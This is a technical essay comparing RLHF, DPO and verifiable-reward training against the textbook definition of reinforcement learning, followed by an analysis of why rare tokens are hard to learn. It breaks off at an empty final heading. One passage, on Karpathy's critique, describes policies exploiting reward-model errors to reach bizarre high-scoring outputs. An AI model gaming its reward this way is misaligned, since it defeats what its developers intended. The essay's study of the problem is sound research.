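In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to try them. They name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important features. They add that in the most interesting cases, an action also affects the next situation and, through it, all later rewards.

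A learner's actions affect which situations it faces next in the full reinforcement learning problem, but not in a *contextual bandit*, the one-action problem that the InstructGPT paper describes.

Sutton and Barto also warn that the name covers both a kind of problem and the methods for solving it, and they trace many confusions to mixing the two. PPO is a method. A developer can run it on a problem that doesn't need it, so a checklist should ask about the problem and the source of the data:

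1. Does the policy learn from the results of actions that it chose itself?
2. Does the reward arrive only after many actions?
3. Do the policy's actions change the situations it meets later?
4. Can the environment respond in ways the policy could not work out beforehand?

The fourth question is less central than the others. In all the textbook's opening examples, from chess to making breakfast, the agent can't fully predict the effects of its actions, but the definition doesn't require this.

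### A whole response as one action

InstructGPT's training drew prompts from a fixed collection, so a bad answer to one prompt did not affect which prompt came next. Within a response, the state changes only when the model adds a token. These two facts are enough to reduce the token-level decision process to a contextual bandit.

In the token-level process, token t earns −β log[ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ], its share of the reference penalty, and the final token also earns the reward model's score r(x, y). The discount is 1. Because every transition is certain, an episode has probability π(y | x), and the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. The expected return is therefore

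For a prompt x, the objective is J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all responses y, with R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. Here π is the policy being trained, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π_ref.

This is the expected reward of a bandit whose actions are complete responses. Every policy has the same J under both descriptions, so the same policy is best under both.

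The network still generates one token at a time. Since ∇log π(y | x) is the sum of the token gradients, REINFORCE on whole responses gives every token in a response the same credit. A learner that treated responses as unrelated actions would need a weight for each one, and Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^270 responses of 60 tokens.

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't set preference fine-tuning apart, because the same steps can turn standard reinforcement learning problems into bandits. Sutton and Barto use tic-tac-toe as their extended example of reinforcement learning. If the opponent always makes the same reply in the same position, the learner's own moves determine the whole game. The learner chooses among nine squares, then at most seven, five, three and one, so it has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 complete plans. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, tic-tac-toe becomes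 a bandit with at most 945 actions. The same reduction applies to the problems PPO was built for, including the deterministic Atari platform and the simulated robots once the starting state is fixed.

REINFORCE on whole responses also discards information. Sutton and Barto criticize evolutionary methods for this, because they play many games with a fixed policy and use only the final results. If the player wins, all of its behavior gets credit, including moves that contributed little or never occurred. A method with a value function can evaluate each position separately. REINFORCE credits only the tokens that were sampled, but it gives every token in a response the same credit, whether or not that token affected the reward. These errors cancel over enough samples, so the method needs more data, but its gradient estimate is still correct on average.

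How much this loses depends on how much the expected reward changes during a response. Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE on whole responses did at least as well as a policy gradient with separate advantages for each token. On the Llama dialogue task, REINFORCE's outputs also varied less in reward (a variance of 2.7 against 3.7), and it assigned higher probability to the answers people had preferred (a perplexity of 27.2 against 39.0, where lower means more probable). But REINFORCE used a running average as its baseline while the other method used a learned critic, so a poor critic could account for the gap. The team did not test rewards for partial responses, where token-level credit would help most, and lists this as a limitation.

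### The reference model, reweighted by reward

Once a whole response is one action, the penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ), summed over all responses.

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z.

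Putting this into the objective makes the reference model cancel:

J = Σ π(y) { r(y) − β log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] } = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π*(y) ].

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy, with score β log Z.

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model assigns the highest probability to A.

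| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the untrained reference model incurs no penalty, so it scores its average reward, 0.50. A policy that always gives C gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30, so it scores −0.30, worse than the untrained model. The best policy scores 0.77. Under that policy, the reward minus the penalty is 0.77 for each of the three responses, so every response has zero advantage and the expected gradient is zero.

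In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the table, where β = 1, each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7, just as a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

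Korbak and colleagues arrive at this reading from a problem with plain reward maximization. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They cite translation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which researchers have seen text lose fluency or variety this way. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a summary, where one might want only the single best text, because it also shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's most likely output is often poor.

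On this view, choosing a target distribution is separate from choosing how to reach it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target could be the reference distribution with the probability of every text containing a curse set to zero and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. A developer can sample from that target without any training by drawing from the reference model until an output contains no curse.

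The paper goes further and argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. Reward maximization degenerates without the penalty, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. The paper concludes that the success comes from minimizing a divergence, which can be redescribed as reinforcement learning only for one choice of reward.

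This is good evidence that reward maximization alone is a poor description of what developers want. It doesn't make the description false, because each of the two objectives can be rewritten as the other. The penalized reward differs from a textbook reward in one way: it contains log π(y) and so changes whenever the policy changes, while a textbook reward comes from the environment. This doesn't affect the gradient, since the extra term is −β E[∇log π(y)], which is zero.

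The posterior may also describe training runs poorly. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and the rewards in the table, the best policy would make C more than 10²¹ times as likely as B, which is effectively collapse. A run that produces varied text with so small a penalty has presumably stopped well short of its optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward is observed to rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing settings.

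### Direct preference optimization

The same formula leads to a training method that generates no text at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the model of human choice that most reward models use, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

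Only the difference in reward matters. Substituting the expression for r(y) above makes β log Z cancel, because it is the same for both responses. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model:

probability of preferring y₁ = σ( β log[ π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ] − β log[ π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ] ).

In the example with β = 1, the logarithm is 1.23 for C and 0.23 for B. The difference is 1, the same as their difference in reward, so the formula gives C a 73 percent chance of beating B. DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit a fixed set of human comparisons as well as possible. The policy serves as the reward model, and the developer needs no critic, no probability ratio against a data-generating policy and no new samples during training.

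Each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability, under the current policy's implied rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every weight is 0.5. Once the preferred response's implied reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is about 0.05 and the pair has little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

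With a 6-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. In a simpler test of steering film reviews toward positive sentiment, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO must have been failing to reach it. The dialogue comparison is weaker, because the public PPO model did no better than its base model and the team then used another method as a stand-in for PPO.

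DPO and PPO are guaranteed to have the same optimum only if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the network can represent π*, and the comparisons cover all the responses. With finite data, the two methods can produce quite different policies.

### Karpathy's objection to the reward

In August 2024, former OpenAI and Tesla researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference fine-tuning with a learned reward model. Karpathy compares RLHF with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players after training on games it won or lost.

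Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they like better. After perhaps 100,000 such choices, a reward model would be trained to imitate them, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. He expects this to fail, partly because an impression of a position is a poor substitute for winning, but mainly because the program would soon find bizarre positions that get high scores by accident. Language models do the same, he writes, and may start answering many prompts with "the" repeated over and over. Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

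He still considers RLHF useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can easily pick the best of several, so comparisons capture human judgment that written demonstrations miss.

The objection is to the reward, not the algorithm. The imagined AlphaGo would still play its own games, and each move would still affect the positions that follow. In the textbook's terms, the reward defines the goal, and the agent's only objective is to maximize it. A policy that exploits errors in its reward model has therefore solved the problem its developers specified, even though they specified the wrong one.

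If Karpathy's diagnosis is right, replacing the reward model with a real check should allow much longer training with nearly the same algorithm. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek R1 made that replacement soon after his post by training with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book's chapter *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* describes the procedure as very similar to RLHF apart from the scoring. Runs grew longer, and many developers removed the reference penalty because the new reward was less prone to over-optimization. Both changes support his diagnosis. His remark that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model at production scale is also now out of date. However, he was asking about open domains, and these developments don't provide a way to score outputs such as jokes.

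In December 2025, Karpathy called training on verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025). His reason, given in a longer extract on hsu.cy (2025), is that nobody knows what ideal reasoning looks like for a language model, so the model has to find out what works. Learning this way is trial and error in Sutton and Barto's sense.

The Decoder, in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, reports that Karpathy considers reward functions unreliable, easy to game, and a bad way to teach intellectual problem solving. He still ranks reinforcement learning above imitating human answers and expects its use to grow. The summary of an interview with him, Dwarkesh's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calls reinforcement learning terrible but everything else much worse.

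### Learning from its own attempts

The best argument for calling preference fine-tuning reinforcement learning is that the policy generates its own training data. It writes a response, receives only a score for that response, is updated, and then writes different responses. Among the researchers in this dispute, Ahmadian and colleagues come closest to this position. They remove most of PPO but deliberately keep reinforcement learning, and they criticize DPO and similar methods for abandoning it entirely to avoid PPO's difficulties.

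A problem can still be reinforcement learning when the transitions are known and the only reward comes at the end. The tic-tac-toe player in Sutton and Barto's textbook knows exactly what the board will look like after each of its own moves, and it gets its only reward at the end of the game. Sutton and Barto add that a learner may begin with prior knowledge, as a pretrained model does, and that some methods for reinforcement learning problems never estimate a value function.

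The three responses in the table show what sampling adds. If people have compared only A with B, DPO's loss depends only on how likely B is relative to A. Any policy that makes B 1.36 times as likely as A fits the data perfectly, whether C has a probability of 0.01 or 0.9. In a real network, shared weights would determine C's probability, but without any evidence about C. A policy that samples its own responses produces C about one time in ten at first and gets a score for it.

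But that score comes from a reward model trained on the same kind of fixed comparisons. If people never judged anything like C, its score for C is a guess. Online sampling therefore produces new responses but no new human judgments, unless people label more responses during training. Exploring also leads the policy to the accidental high scores that Karpathy describes.

The experimental results are mixed. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit summarizers on news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36 percent of the time and PPO's 26 percent, even though PPO had trained on extra prompts that might have helped it. In *Back to Basics*, RLOO and RAFT with four samples per prompt beat DPO in every comparison. The RLOO and RAFT results suggest that fresh samples and a reward model help, but they aren't evidence for using a policy gradient specifically, because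 RAFT doesn't use one.

### The checklist applied

The last row of the table adds Karpathy's question, which the textbook definition doesn't ask.

| | Online RLHF | DPO | Verifiable rewards, one response | Tool use over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its own actions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reward after many actions | yes, after the last token | no reward | yes, often after thousands of tokens | yes, often after several turns |
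| Actions change later situations | only within a response | no actions in training | only within a response | yes, including what the tools return |
| Environment can surprise the policy | no | no | no | yes |
| Reward measures the real goal | no, a learned stand-in | no reward, fits human choices directly | mostly, where a check exists | depends on the check |

DPO fails the checklist outright. It solves the same optimization problem on paper, but it does so by supervised learning from a fixed dataset.

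Training on mathematics questions with a verifiable reward has the same problem structure as online RLHF, and it can equally be reduced to a bandit problem, however long the solutions are. It differs in how much it relies on trial and error. The model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so many developers keep just those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, according to the RLHF Book. In the related practice of reinforcement fine-tuning, developers may train on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

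When developers also drop the reference penalty, there is no β and the Bayesian reading no longer applies. The best policy is also no longer unique. With rewards of 0 and 1, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it has one way of solving each problem or fifty. The objective therefore allows collapse onto a single correct solution, though it doesn't force the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

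Tool use over several turns is the clearest case of the full problem. When a model searches the web, reads the results and searches again, the probability of the whole transcript is

(product of the model's token probabilities) × (product of the probabilities of the search results).

The model controls only the first factor. It can't choose a complete transcript in advance, because its second query depends on results it hasn't seen yet. A developer may still give the whole transcript a single reward, even though it contains several actions, and use REINFORCE, because the second factor drops out of the gradient just as the cart's physics did.

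The exact solution also fails here. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories, and the algebra is unchanged. But if the search results involve chance, reweighting transcripts by reward makes lucky results more probable as well as good queries, and the policy controls only the queries. If a tool always gives the same output for the same input, as a calculator does, the policy can match the target in principle, and the problem again reduces to a bandit, as it does for tic-tac-toe.

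### Which parts of PPO each label removes

If preference fine-tuning is a contextual bandit, the discount factor and λ have no purpose, because there are no later rewards to weight. Per-token advantages and a critic that scores partial responses are also unnecessary. A baseline for each prompt is still useful, and RLOO computes one from the rewards of other responses sampled for the same prompt.

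Treating preference fine-tuning as a bandit problem doesn't remove the need to limit policy change, but the limit then guards against noise instead of bias. In a bandit, the prompts don't depend on the policy, so the old and new policies are given the same prompts, and weighting each old response by its full probability ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward. But small changes in each token's probability multiply into very large ratios for long responses, and a few such responses would dominate a batch.

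If the task is inference, the entropy bonus is redundant, because the reference penalty already contains one:

−β × KL = β × (entropy of the policy) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The first term, with coefficient β, rewards spread-out probabilities, and the second keeps the spread on text that is likely under the reference model. A plain entropy bonus lacks the second term, so it would reward spreading probability over nonsense as much as over sensible text.

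Rafailov and colleagues also use the inference view to explain what a critic does in preference fine-tuning. The quantity β log Z, which was 0.77 in the example, is the best attainable score for a prompt. Subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but leaving it out can make the policy gradient noisy. PPO's critic can learn to compensate for the missing term, though Rafailov and colleagues note that this is hard to do well. DPO doesn't need to compute the term at all. In this view, clipping is a detail of one way to approximate the posterior, and a developer who uses rejection sampling or DPO can do without it.

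Every part of PPO still has a purpose if Karpathy is right, but none of them solves the problem he raises. Even with clipping, a policy can reach the reward model's errors in many small steps. His argument is a reason to keep the reference penalty and early stopping when the reward is learned, and to relax them when the reward is a trustworthy check.

Calling preference fine-tuning full reinforcement learning neither rules out nor justifies any part of PPO, because Sutton and Barto's definition describes the problem and doesn't cover solution methods such as critics or clipping. Tool use restores one of the original reasons for PPO's components. When search results can vary, a transcript's reward depends partly on chance outside the model, so even a good query can fail.

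## Why rare tokens are hard to learn with a large vocabulary

The policy has to find good actions among tens of thousands of tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the size of the vocabulary hardly matters after fine-tuning, because the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the gradients stay mild. Five years earlier, machine translation researchers had blamed the same concentration for reinforcement learning's limited gains.

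### The gradient in a single context

Fix one context, and suppose a reward r(a) arrives as soon as the model picks token a. The softmax function turns each token's raw score z(a), called its logit, into a probability:

π(a) = exp( z(a) ) / Σ exp( z(b) ), summed over the vocabulary.

The expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a). Raising the logit of one token b increases π(b) at the rate π(b)(1 − π(b)) and lowers every other π(a) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives

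∂J/∂z(b) = π(b) r(b) − π(b) Σ π(a) r(a) = π(b) [ r(b) − J ].

The expected change in a token's logit is the learning rate times the token's probability times its advantage, which is its reward above average. If one token has ten times the advantage of another but a hundredth of its probability, its logit changes a tenth as fast on average.

Suppose one good token earns a reward of 1 and a single other token, which has the rest of the probability, earns 0. The last two rows of the table assume REINFORCE with one token sampled per step, no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1.

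| | Good token at 0.25 | Good token at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in its logit, per unit of learning rate | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Change in its logit when the model does sample it | 0.75 | 0.9999 |
| Average number of draws before it first comes up | 4 | 10,000 |
| Rewarded draws to reach a probability of 0.5 | 9 | 51 |
| All draws to reach a probability of 0.5, on average | 26 | 55,000 |

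The rare token gets a slightly larger update each time the model samples it, but this happens only once in 10,000 draws, so the token stays rare for most of the 55,000 draws.

The formula does not depend on vocabulary size, so the policy learns a good token with probability 0.25 equally fast whether it has two actions or 32,000. A large vocabulary matters because it can contain good tokens with tiny probabilities.

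Supervised training avoids this delay because the model doesn't have to sample the good token b itself. Each demonstration containing b raises its logit by 1 − π(b), about as much as 10,000 draws from the policy would.

### Shared weights

A language model computes the logit of each token b as the dot product of the token's output vector w(b) and a vector h computed from the text so far, rather than storing a separate logit for each context. If the model samples "however" in one proof and is rewarded, the update changes w("however"), which also raises the word's logit in other contexts with a similar h. The update changes h too, which raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors are similar to w("however").

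Suppose 1,000 contexts are so similar that what the model learns in one applies fully to the others. If the model samples one token from each context per round, a token with probability 0.0001 in all of them appears about once every ten rounds, compared with once every 10,000 rounds in a single context. Learning transfers less between real contexts, and transfer can also hurt, since a token that is good in one context may be bad in a thousand similar ones.

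Training on text depends heavily on this transfer, because exactly the same context rarely comes up more than a few times in a run. The policy would never make the 55,000 draws in the table in a single context.

### Machine translation in 2019

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated reinforcement learning in one context at a time, with no weights shared between contexts. The policy was just a softmax over 30,715 token logits, initialized from a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens with the highest initial probability, and 0 for the rest.

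The best token became the most probable one within 100,000 steps only when it had started in second place. When it started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, about the estimated length of a real training run. These conditions were also favorable to learning. The rewards had no noise, and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate for translation models, because nothing lower produced any improvement.

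Part of the difficulty follows from the formula. Suppose the top token has probability 0.4 and reward 1, the best token has probability 0.05 and reward 2, other tokens with reward 1 share 0.25, and tokens with reward 0 share the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.75. The top token's logit rises by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, while the best token's rises by only 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.0625. Training therefore widens the gap between their logits at first, even though the best token has twice the reward.

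In the next experiment, every token received the same reward of 1. The policy should learn nothing from this on average, since every token's reward equals the mean. But in single steps from 10,000 starting distributions, the ten most likely tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it, and mean entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85 nats.

For example, when a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it draws the likely token nine times in ten, and that token's logit rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. One time in ten it draws the other token, whose logit rises by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, but the policy usually ends up a little sharper in a context that training visits only once. With more visits, a policy that happens to drift close to certainty tends to stay there, because drawing a near-certain token produces almost no gradient.

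Real translation training showed the same pattern. Choshen and colleagues trained a German-to-English system to maximize BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and mean entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 nats. With a constant reward, BLEU still rose to 30.72. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from sharpening, which tends to raise BLEU regardless of what caused the sharpening.

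The model's existing rankings limited what reinforcement learning could change. The model already ranked the reference translation's token first in about two thirds of contexts, and fourth or lower in roughly half of the others. Reinforcement learning moved some tokens from second place to first but changed little further down the ranking.

The constant-reward result doesn't carry over to current methods such as RLOO and GRPO, where a constant reward gives every response an advantage of exactly zero and so leaves the policy unchanged. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline to center the reward on zero, their translation model stopped learning, which they took as a sign that the reward had not been driving the improvement. The slow rise of low-ranked tokens is harder to avoid, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

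### Fewer tokens, or tokens in groups

Three members of the same group later tested whether the number of actions was the cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) trained systems to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English, using 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs for each language. In one experiment they reduced the output vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000.

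Another experiment kept a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and changed the output layer. If two tokens have the same output vector, a reward for either one updates the layers below in the same way, so the policy in effect has fewer actions to tell apart. A simulation with ten real actions, each copied 400 times, supported this idea. The network learned faster when all copies of an action started with the same output vector, and faster still when the output layer was also frozen. With a frozen random output layer, it didn't learn at all.

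For translation, the team used frozen output vectors from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on far more text. These vectors put different forms of a word, such as "box" and "boxes", closer together than the translation model's own vectors did, but they hardly distinguished synonyms from random pairs of words. The table averages BLEU over the four languages.

| System | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
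|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | 17.4 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 tokens | 15.2 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| BERT's vocabulary, ordinary output layer | 17.0 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT's vocabulary and frozen output vectors | 18.1 | 18.7 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved BLEU four times as much with the small vocabulary as with the large one. It also moved reference tokens into first place more than twice as often, and from lower ranks. But the small-vocabulary systems started two BLEU points behind and finished more than a point behind. Weaker models have more easy mistakes to correct, so the smaller number of actions may not fully explain the larger gain.

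With a smaller vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces, each piece occurs in many words, so its output vector gets much more training than a rare word's would. Shrinking the vocabulary doesn't by itself make the rare word come up more often. A word with probability 0.0001 might become three pieces with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the model would still write the whole word about once in 10,000 tries.

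Yehudai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the BERT output layer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.5 BLEU points on average, and two professional translators also rated its output higher. As the table shows, BERT's vectors had already added 1.1 of those points after supervised training, which leaves about 0.4 points for better reinforcement learning. That is still a real effect, because the gain from reinforcement learning roughly tripled, and changing the random seed moved BLEU by only about 0.01.

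### Mild gradients can hide good tokens

Ahmadian and colleagues were concerned with noise, while the translation researchers were concerned with tokens that the policy almost never tries, so both can be right about the same model.

Take a policy that gives 0.9999 to a bad token and 0.0001 to a good one. The measure of gradient size from the argument for REINFORCE, 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities, is 0.0002 here, about as mild as a gradient can be. The useful part of the gradient has shrunk even more. With a reward of 1 for the good token and 0 for the bad one, the ratio of noise to signal in a single draw is

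√( (1 − p) / p ), where p is the good token's probability.

At p = 0.25 the noise-to-signal ratio is 1.7, and averaging three draws reduces the noise to the size of the signal. At p = 0.0001 the ratio is 100, and it takes 10,000 draws. Training stays stable even then, but that isn't evidence that the policy is learning anything.

The difficulty of learning rare tokens matters less when the policy already gives good tokens high probability. A chatbot can give a helpful answer in many ways, and supervised fine-tuning has usually made several of them likely, so preference fine-tuning may never need rare tokens. The experiments in *Back to Basics* are consistent with this, but they compared win rates and didn't measure which tokens' probabilities changed.

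Choshen and colleagues assumed that each context has exactly one right token, which is pessimistic for most writing and most proof steps.

Current runs also sample far more tokens than the translation systems did. A batch of 500 responses of 5,000 tokens each contains 2.5 million sampled tokens. If one context in a hundred had a useful token with probability 0.0001, the model would sample such a token two or three times per batch. Each would occur in a different context, and its response would get one reward for all 5,000 tokens, so the learning signal would be weak and would spread to other contexts only through shared weights.

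### Which tokens reinforcement learning promotes

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model's token probabilities before and after training. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with verifiable rewards. One came from SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and the other from the DAPO recipe, which has a looser upper clipping limit and no reference penalty. The paper takes solutions that each trained model wrote to 2024 AIME problems and computes the next-token probabilities of both the trained and the untrained model at every position. It counts a position as changed when a symmetric measure of divergence between the two distributions, which has a maximum of 0.69, is above 0.1.

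| | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | over 98% | over 83% |
| Changed positions where the new top token was in the untrained model's top three | over 90% | over 80% |
| Changed positions where the untrained model gave the new top token less than 0.01 | almost none | about 5% |
| Accuracy (untrained model: 8%) | 26% | 45% |

Training mostly reordered the few tokens that the model already ranked highest. At about 30 percent of the changed positions, the top token stayed the same and only the probabilities shifted. This is close to what the 2019 simulation predicted, where second was the best starting rank for a token.

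However, reordering alone raised accuracy from 8 to 45 percent here, although the translation researchers had dismissed it as something simpler reranking methods could do. The team also let the untrained model write solutions, replacing its token with the trained model's choice only where the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens brought it up to SimpleRL's accuracy, and replacing about 8 percent, or 280 tokens per solution, brought it up to DAPO's. Putting the untrained model's tokens back into the trained models' solutions destroyed the gains in the same way. Small choices between plausible words seem to lead to quite different solutions.

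If 5 percent of those 280 replacements were tokens to which the untrained model had given a probability below 0.01, a solution would still contain about 14 of them. Meng and colleagues caution that promotions of such tokens could be important despite being rare, because the stronger model made more of them. That comparison is loose, since DAPO and SimpleRL trained on different data. In a controlled comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, however, a looser upper clipping limit also led to substantially more promotions of tokens that had started out very improbable. Clipping, rather than the softmax, is therefore part of why rare tokens are seldom promoted.

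In the same study, supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than DAPO did, as one would expect if demonstrations can teach a token without the policy having to sample it first. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found the same difference with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning moved the model's distributions less and mainly changed the rank of logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised training also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

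The update for each sampled token is proportional in size to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. Another paper by many of the same researchers, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the few improbable tokens in a batch accounted for most of the total gradient. The tokens whose probability rose by the largest factor during training had also been improbable at the start.

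To test whether low-probability tokens were necessary, the team removed them from the training samples by letting the model sample only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability. Accuracy dropped substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further. But a filter also changes the distribution that the samples come from, and unless the trainer corrects for that, part of the drop could come from another form of mismatch.

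Giving more weight to the advantages of improbable tokens raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three competitions from 42.1 to 43.8 percent. An earlier method that favors likely tokens reached a similar 43.1 percent with a tighter clipping limit. The two methods differed more in the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 62.3 percent with more weight on improbable tokens, 53.6 percent with more weight on likely ones and 57.9 percent for plain DAPO.

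The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because a token can be both improbable and highly ranked. If the top-ranked token has probability 0.97, the second may have 0.02. Sampling produces that second token about once in 50 draws, which is frequent enough to learn from, but a top-p filter at 95 percent would remove it. Much of the useful learning on "rare" tokens may involve second- and third-ranked tokens like this one.

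The same bias applies to whole solutions. If the action is the full response, the softmax argument implies that a correct solution gets more reinforcement when the model was already likely to produce it. *CoRPO* (2025) summarizes earlier work that found this bias in GRPO and linked it to probability concentrating on a narrow set of solutions. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reversed the pattern by changing the reward to favor correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce. Making two or three passes over each batch left the bias in place but reinforced everything more strongly, so improbable solutions also gained enough probability. The program learns more from a rare success when it trains on it several times, but the policy also changes more per batch.

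*CoRPO* also cites a finding that punishing wrong solutions alone preserves variety better than rewarding correct ones alone. The softmax may explain why, since lowering the logit of a common bad token raises the probability of every other token by the same factor, including tokens the model has never sampled. But halving the bad token's odds, which lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.82, raises a good token's probability only from 0.0001 to 0.00018, and useless tokens gain just as much proportionally.

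*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that training can reach further into the tail. In its method, the model scores each of its correct solutions again with a known solution in view. Tokens that become less likely the second time get extra weight, on the theory that they mark the model's own route to the answer. The paper compares models before and after training, using 30 problems that the starting model usually failed. At changed positions, plain GRPO kept about 80 percent of the starting model's top 20 candidates, while the new method kept about 50 percent. The new method also raised tokens with starting probabilities below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

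The method also scored higher than GRPO, averaging 37.4 percent over six sets of competition problems compared with 31.7 percent on a 4-billion-parameter base model. On an 8-billion-parameter model already trained in reasoning, the lead shrank to 1.6 points. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the promoted tail tokens caused the improvement, and the extra weight also changed how credit was spread over all the other tokens in a correct solution.

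### Experiments that could settle it

A small change to the replacement method of Meng and colleagues, which swapped tokens wherever the two models diverged, could answer the question about the tail. One run would undo only the promotions from below 0.01 probability, and another would undo an equal number of reorderings among the top three tokens. If accuracy fell much further per token in the first run, rare promotions would matter more than their number suggests.

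To measure how learning speed depends on starting probability, a researcher could take a model that can solve a task and use supervised training to lower the probability p of one necessary step to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001. The researcher would then count the samples that reinforcement learning needs to restore that step. A count that grew in proportion to 1/p would match the single-context calculation, and slower growth would measure how much shared weights help.

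The effect of the vocabulary itself needs a fairer test than the one in 2022. The test should compare two models that have different vocabularies but start out equally accurate, so that neither has more easy mistakes to fix. All of the token-rank measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from training with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics and mostly with Qwen models. None come from preference fine-tuning, the setting in which Ahmadian and colleagues made their claim.

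## Restricting learning to the likely tokens

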